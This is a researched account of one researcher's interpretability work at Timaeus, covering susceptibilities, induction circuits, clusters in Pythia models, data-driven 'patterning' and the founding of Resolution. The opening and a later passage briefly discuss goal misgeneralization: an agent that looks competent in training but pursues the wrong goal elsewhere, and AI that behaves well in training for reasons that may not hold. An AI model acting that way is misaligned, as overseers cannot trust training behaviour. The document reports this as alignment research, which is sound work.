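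Baker had predicted this pattern to kave in 2023, and it appeared in an environment similar to the maze he had found uninformative. The middle stage is the most relevant to alignment. If training had stopped there, the agent would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but would often have missed it elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues can now describe such a stage in terms of regret and complexity. But their evidence comes from one simple grid, and Baker's theorem would also need a way to identify an agent's values and compare them with a person's.

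## Research at Timaeus: measuring structure in small language models, 2025 onward

In 2024 Baker thought language models were too complex a starting point for a theory of how values form. By April 2025 Baker was studying a language model at Timaeus, but one so small that researchers already knew what many of its parts did. Baker had also moved from studying the values of agents to the more basic question of how a model's parts respond to patterns in its training text.

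### Timaeus and Baker's collaborators

Timaeus began with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. Baker's two MATS mentors led it, Hoogland as executive director and Murfet as director of research. Hoogland has a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-tech company, according to Timaeus's launch announcement. Murfet worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic at the University of Melbourne and left academia in early 2025, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He gave up a tenured post to do so. Murfet and George Wang, one of Timaeus's first research assistants, co-wrote all three of Baker's papers there.

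The earliest dated evidence of Baker at Timaeus is the April 2025 paper, which lists Timaeus as Baker's affiliation. An undated copy of Timaeus's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows 20 datasets recently updated by D0TheMath, Baker's old handle. Judging by their names, the datasets record how a small model's loss changes when researchers switch off its attention heads one at a time. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text.

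### How susceptibilities work

Timaeus researchers had already estimated the LLC of individual attention heads. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, went further and measured how a head responds to a small change in the training data. For example, they might shift the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, slightly towards code from GitHub:

shifted data = (1 − h) × original text + h × GitHub text

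They called the response a susceptibility, a term from physics, where it describes how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

They defined a single head's response in terms of φ, the amount by which the model's loss rises when the head's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The average of φ over nearby settings is closely related to the head's LLC. A susceptibility is therefore roughly the rate at which the head's effective complexity changes as h rises from zero.

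Measuring this directly would mean repeating the analysis on the shifted data. Baker and colleagues used a formula that avoids this:

susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on GitHub text minus the loss on the original text, both computed with the same weights. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

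The formula has a minus sign because adding GitHub text makes weight settings that do badly on that text less probable. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average φ goes down. The formula predicts how the average φ will respond to new data from how φ and ΔL vary together under the old data.

To estimate the covariance, the researchers sample nearby weights in small noisy steps, as they do for the LLC. Each step combines a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. Over time, this should visit settings with a probability proportional to

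exp(−nβ × loss − γ/2 × distance²)

where distance is how far the weights have moved, nβ controls how strongly the process avoids high loss, and γ controls how strongly it stays near the start. The researchers record φ and ΔL along the way. The covariance is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and the final estimate is an average over several such runs.

### Expression and suppression

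The same method works for a single token (a word or piece of a word) if the researchers replace the loss on GitHub text with the loss on that token in one context. Averaging the resulting susceptibilities over many GitHub tokens gives the susceptibility for GitHub as a whole.

Suppose the sampling process visits three settings of a head's weights, and the losses change as follows:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Susceptibility |
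|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (φ) | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 | – |
| Loss on token A | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.013 |
| Loss on token B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.013 |
| Loss on token C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.007 |

Damaging the head makes token A much harder to predict, so the head was probably helping to predict it. The same damage makes token B easier to predict, so the head was probably lowering its probability, perhaps by raising that of a different token. Baker and colleagues call the first effect expression, which has a negative sign, and the second suppression, which has a positive sign.

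Token C complicates this interpretation. The head has no effect on token C, yet the token's susceptibility is positive because the formula compares each token with the average token. A positive value may therefore mean that a head opposes a token, or only that it helps with that token less than with the average one.

### What the first paper found

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer (the standard design for language models) with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and none of the other processing layers that transformers usually contain. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and calculated a susceptibility for every token and head. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on each layer separately:

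| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word starts and spaces versus word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Repeated sequences versus word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

The first component was nearly the same for every head. Baker and colleagues interpreted it as word segmentation, which means working out where words begin and end. This is also one of the first problems infants solve when learning a language.

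The main result is that the second component separates the model's induction circuit from its other heads. An induction circuit is a group of heads that work together to predict repeated text, such as guessing "cat" after "the" when "the cat" appeared earlier. Earlier research had found that five of this model's heads form such a circuit. Those five had positive weights on the second component, and the other eleven had negative weights. The circuit also stood out in this way in three more models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

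This is good evidence that susceptibilities contain real information about how the model works, since the calculation included no information about which heads belonged together. The small share of variance could suggest noise, but noise would be unlikely to pick out the same circuit in four models. The role of the other eleven heads is less certain. Baker and colleagues concluded that these heads suppress repeated sequences, but they may just contribute less to predicting such sequences.

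The third component was harder to interpret. Five heads had positive weights, and three were known to help predict closing brackets. A fourth seemed to specialise in phrases such as verbs with particles, though it also responded to web addresses, where "://" and a later "/" act a little like a pair of brackets.

The researchers also compared susceptibilities with the effect of switching heads off, a more common way to study heads, and found very little correlation. The two methods therefore measure different things, which makes susceptibilities potentially more useful but also hard to confirm with the usual method.

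Baker and colleagues considered sampling the method's main weakness. They had a limited understanding of how its settings affect the results, and successive samples resemble each other, so a long run gives less information than the same number of independent samples. Each head also needs its own samples, so studying large models takes a lot of compute. Because researchers had already identified the induction circuit, the paper mostly showed that the method could recover a known structure.

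The paper's first title was *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities*. Baker gave a talk with the same title at an online seminar on singular learning theory, and Timaeus' *Latest News* lists the talk under 28 May 2025. The paper names Baker and Wang as equal contributors and Hoogland and Murfet as the other authors. The later version, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, added Vinayak Pathak as an author (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

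### Watching the structure form

The next paper, *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker, Andrew Gordon and Murfet, August 2025), followed the same small model's susceptibilities through training to look for structure that nobody had described before.

Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues treated these as coordinates and used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to put tokens with similar values near each other. They compared their approach to embryology, likening tokens to cells and susceptibilities to the activity of each cell's genes.

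The finished model's tokens formed a long, thin shape they called the rainbow serpent. It is long because one component explains most of the variation, about 99% at step 900 and 95% at the end of training. When they coloured the tokens by type, stripes appeared. The stripes were barely visible at step 900, but by step 9,000 word starts and word endings had moved towards opposite ends. The serpent also grew thicker from back to belly as repeated sequences separated from other tokens. This happened while the induction circuit was forming, so the picture matched what researchers already knew.

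Wang and colleagues discovered a "spacing fin", a group of spaces, line breaks and tabs that split off from the main body, and linked it to the model counting spacing tokens. The fin may be important partly because the model's small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens often leaves a space as a separate token instead of attaching it to the next word.

UMAP can distort distances and make data look more evenly spread than they are, so Wang and colleagues concentrated on large features and also plotted the average susceptibilities for each type of token. The other three models had similar shapes, with the same types of token in roughly the same places. But all four had the same design and training text, so this similarity does not show that other kinds of model would develop the same way.

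### Hundreds of patterns

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues moved to a larger model and no longer relied on pictures. The January paper lists Gordon and Baker as equal contributors and names Wang, William Snell, Stan van Wingerden and Murfet as the other authors. Its listing at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has the same six names in a different order.

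They studied Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters from an open family called Pythia. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile and calculated a list of susceptibilities for each, which gave them 780,000 lists. After removing the variation that all heads shared, they connected each token to those with the most similar lists and searched the resulting network for clusters. Their measure of a good cluster was approximately

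conductance = connections leaving the group ÷ all connections of its members

If a group's members have 1,000 connections in total and 50 of these lead outside, its conductance is 0.05. A low value means the group is well separated from the rest.

The search found 510 clusters. One contained words that introduce a logical conclusion, such as "thus" and "therefore". Another contained the 2 in expressions such as a², and a third contained the endings of "I'm" and "I've". The clusters often separated different uses of the same token. Full stops in decimals were in a different cluster from those at the end of sentences, and asterisks for multiplication were separate from asterisks for emphasis.

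Gordon and colleagues also had a theory of why clusters form. It treats the reasons why one token follows another as a set of basic patterns in the data, called modes. A token's susceptibility is then

Σ (strength of each mode in the token × model's response to that mode) − a constant

Two tokens should have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if the model has not learned to respond to the difference between them. The theory is hard to test directly because calculating the modes would require knowing the true probability of every continuation of every text.

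The researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity down into simpler parts. About half of the clusters matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in the larger Pythia-70M, which suggests that two quite different methods detect some of the same structure. The remaining clusters may be structure that the autoencoders missed, or groupings that matter little to the model.

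The clusters also stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as Pythia-14M, so they were probably not a quirk of one small model. But the researchers reused clusters they had already found, so they could not have found more complicated patterns that only the larger models had learned.

### From reading structure to changing it

*Towards Spectroscopy* appears to be Baker's most recent paper, but other researchers have continued the work. In 2023 Baker hoped to work backwards from the values an AI should have to the training that would produce them. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried something similar with internal structure. Susceptibilities predict how a change in data will affect a model, so Wang and Murfet reversed the calculation to find the data that would produce a desired change.

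They first retrained the 3-million-parameter model with more or less weight on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. More weight made the circuit form sooner, while less weight delayed or prevented it. They also stunted the spacing fin and grew a similar one for brackets. These experiments strengthen Baker's earlier results by showing that susceptibilities can predict the effects of an intervention as well as describe a finished model.

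Another experiment is closer to an alignment problem. Wang and Murfet trained models to classify strings of brackets, using examples that either of two rules would classify correctly. One rule is that the brackets must be properly nested, and the other is only that there must be as many opening brackets as closing ones, so the rules give different answers for a string such as ")(". The researchers changed the proportion of models that learned each rule by changing the training data to raise the LLC of the unwanted solution.

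Developers face the same difficulty when an AI behaves well in training for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. But here the researchers knew both rules in advance and could calculate susceptibilities for each. Nobody has a comparable list of the values a large model might learn.

Susceptibilities have also led to a successful prediction outside language. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer on grids of filled and empty squares, each with a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn about these paths more easily from grids with fewer filled squares. When the researchers retrained it with more of those grids, it learned more quickly to produce connected paths. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing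 Machines*, applied the method to 38,019 simple computing machines and recovered features of the algorithms the machines used.

The most serious doubt is still about sampling. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined the standard sampling procedure in Pythia-1B and found that it moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Samples that far from the trained weights may describe a badly damaged model instead of the trained one. When the paper strengthened the procedure's pull towards the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing except that pull.

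Timaeus had reported in early 2025 that a few hundred samples often gave consistent estimates even in large models. That doesn't answer the objection, because consistent estimates could all come from the wrong region. Ji and colleagues tested LLC estimates, not susceptibilities, and their finding may not apply to Baker's much smaller model. But susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, so the problem could affect their use on large models.

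Ji and colleagues developed a sampling method that stays where the model's predictions are preserved, and compared its results with the effects of removing parts of the model. During training, changes in one measure of the loss's curvature correlated at about 0.5 with changes in those effects, though this was largely a trend across the whole model. In the final model, the agreement between geometry and effects was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The second comparison was less fair because they had not identified the relevant circuit for natural text, but the drop is still a reason for caution about results from simple tasks.

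### Timaeus researchers and Resolution

In 2026 much of Timaeus's leadership helped start a larger nonprofit, Resolution, with members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its named founders include Murfet and Hoogland, along with Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research. The only available source for the founding month is a job-listing page, Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, which lists May.

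The founders first called the organisation Sequent but renamed it two weeks after the launch because a former colleague had recently started a company with the same name. The new name refers both to a method of logical proof and to the resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that turns a singular shape into a smoother one that is easier to analyse.

Resolution's founders want reasons to expect an AI to be safe before anyone trains it, and think testing alone is unlikely to provide them. They expect singular learning theory to help identify when and how to intervene in training. The theory would not determine what behaviour developers should aim for, so the founders plan to combine it with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They also plan to automate much of the research.

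Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had supported the first susceptibilities paper. It later gave Resolution a $160 million grant, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part alone is more than 40 times Timaeus's funding for 2025.

The launch announcement says that other Timaeus researchers would join but does not name them. By September 2026 Billy Snikkers, who co-wrote the paper on computing machines, listed Resolution as an affiliation. It is not known whether Baker also moved there.
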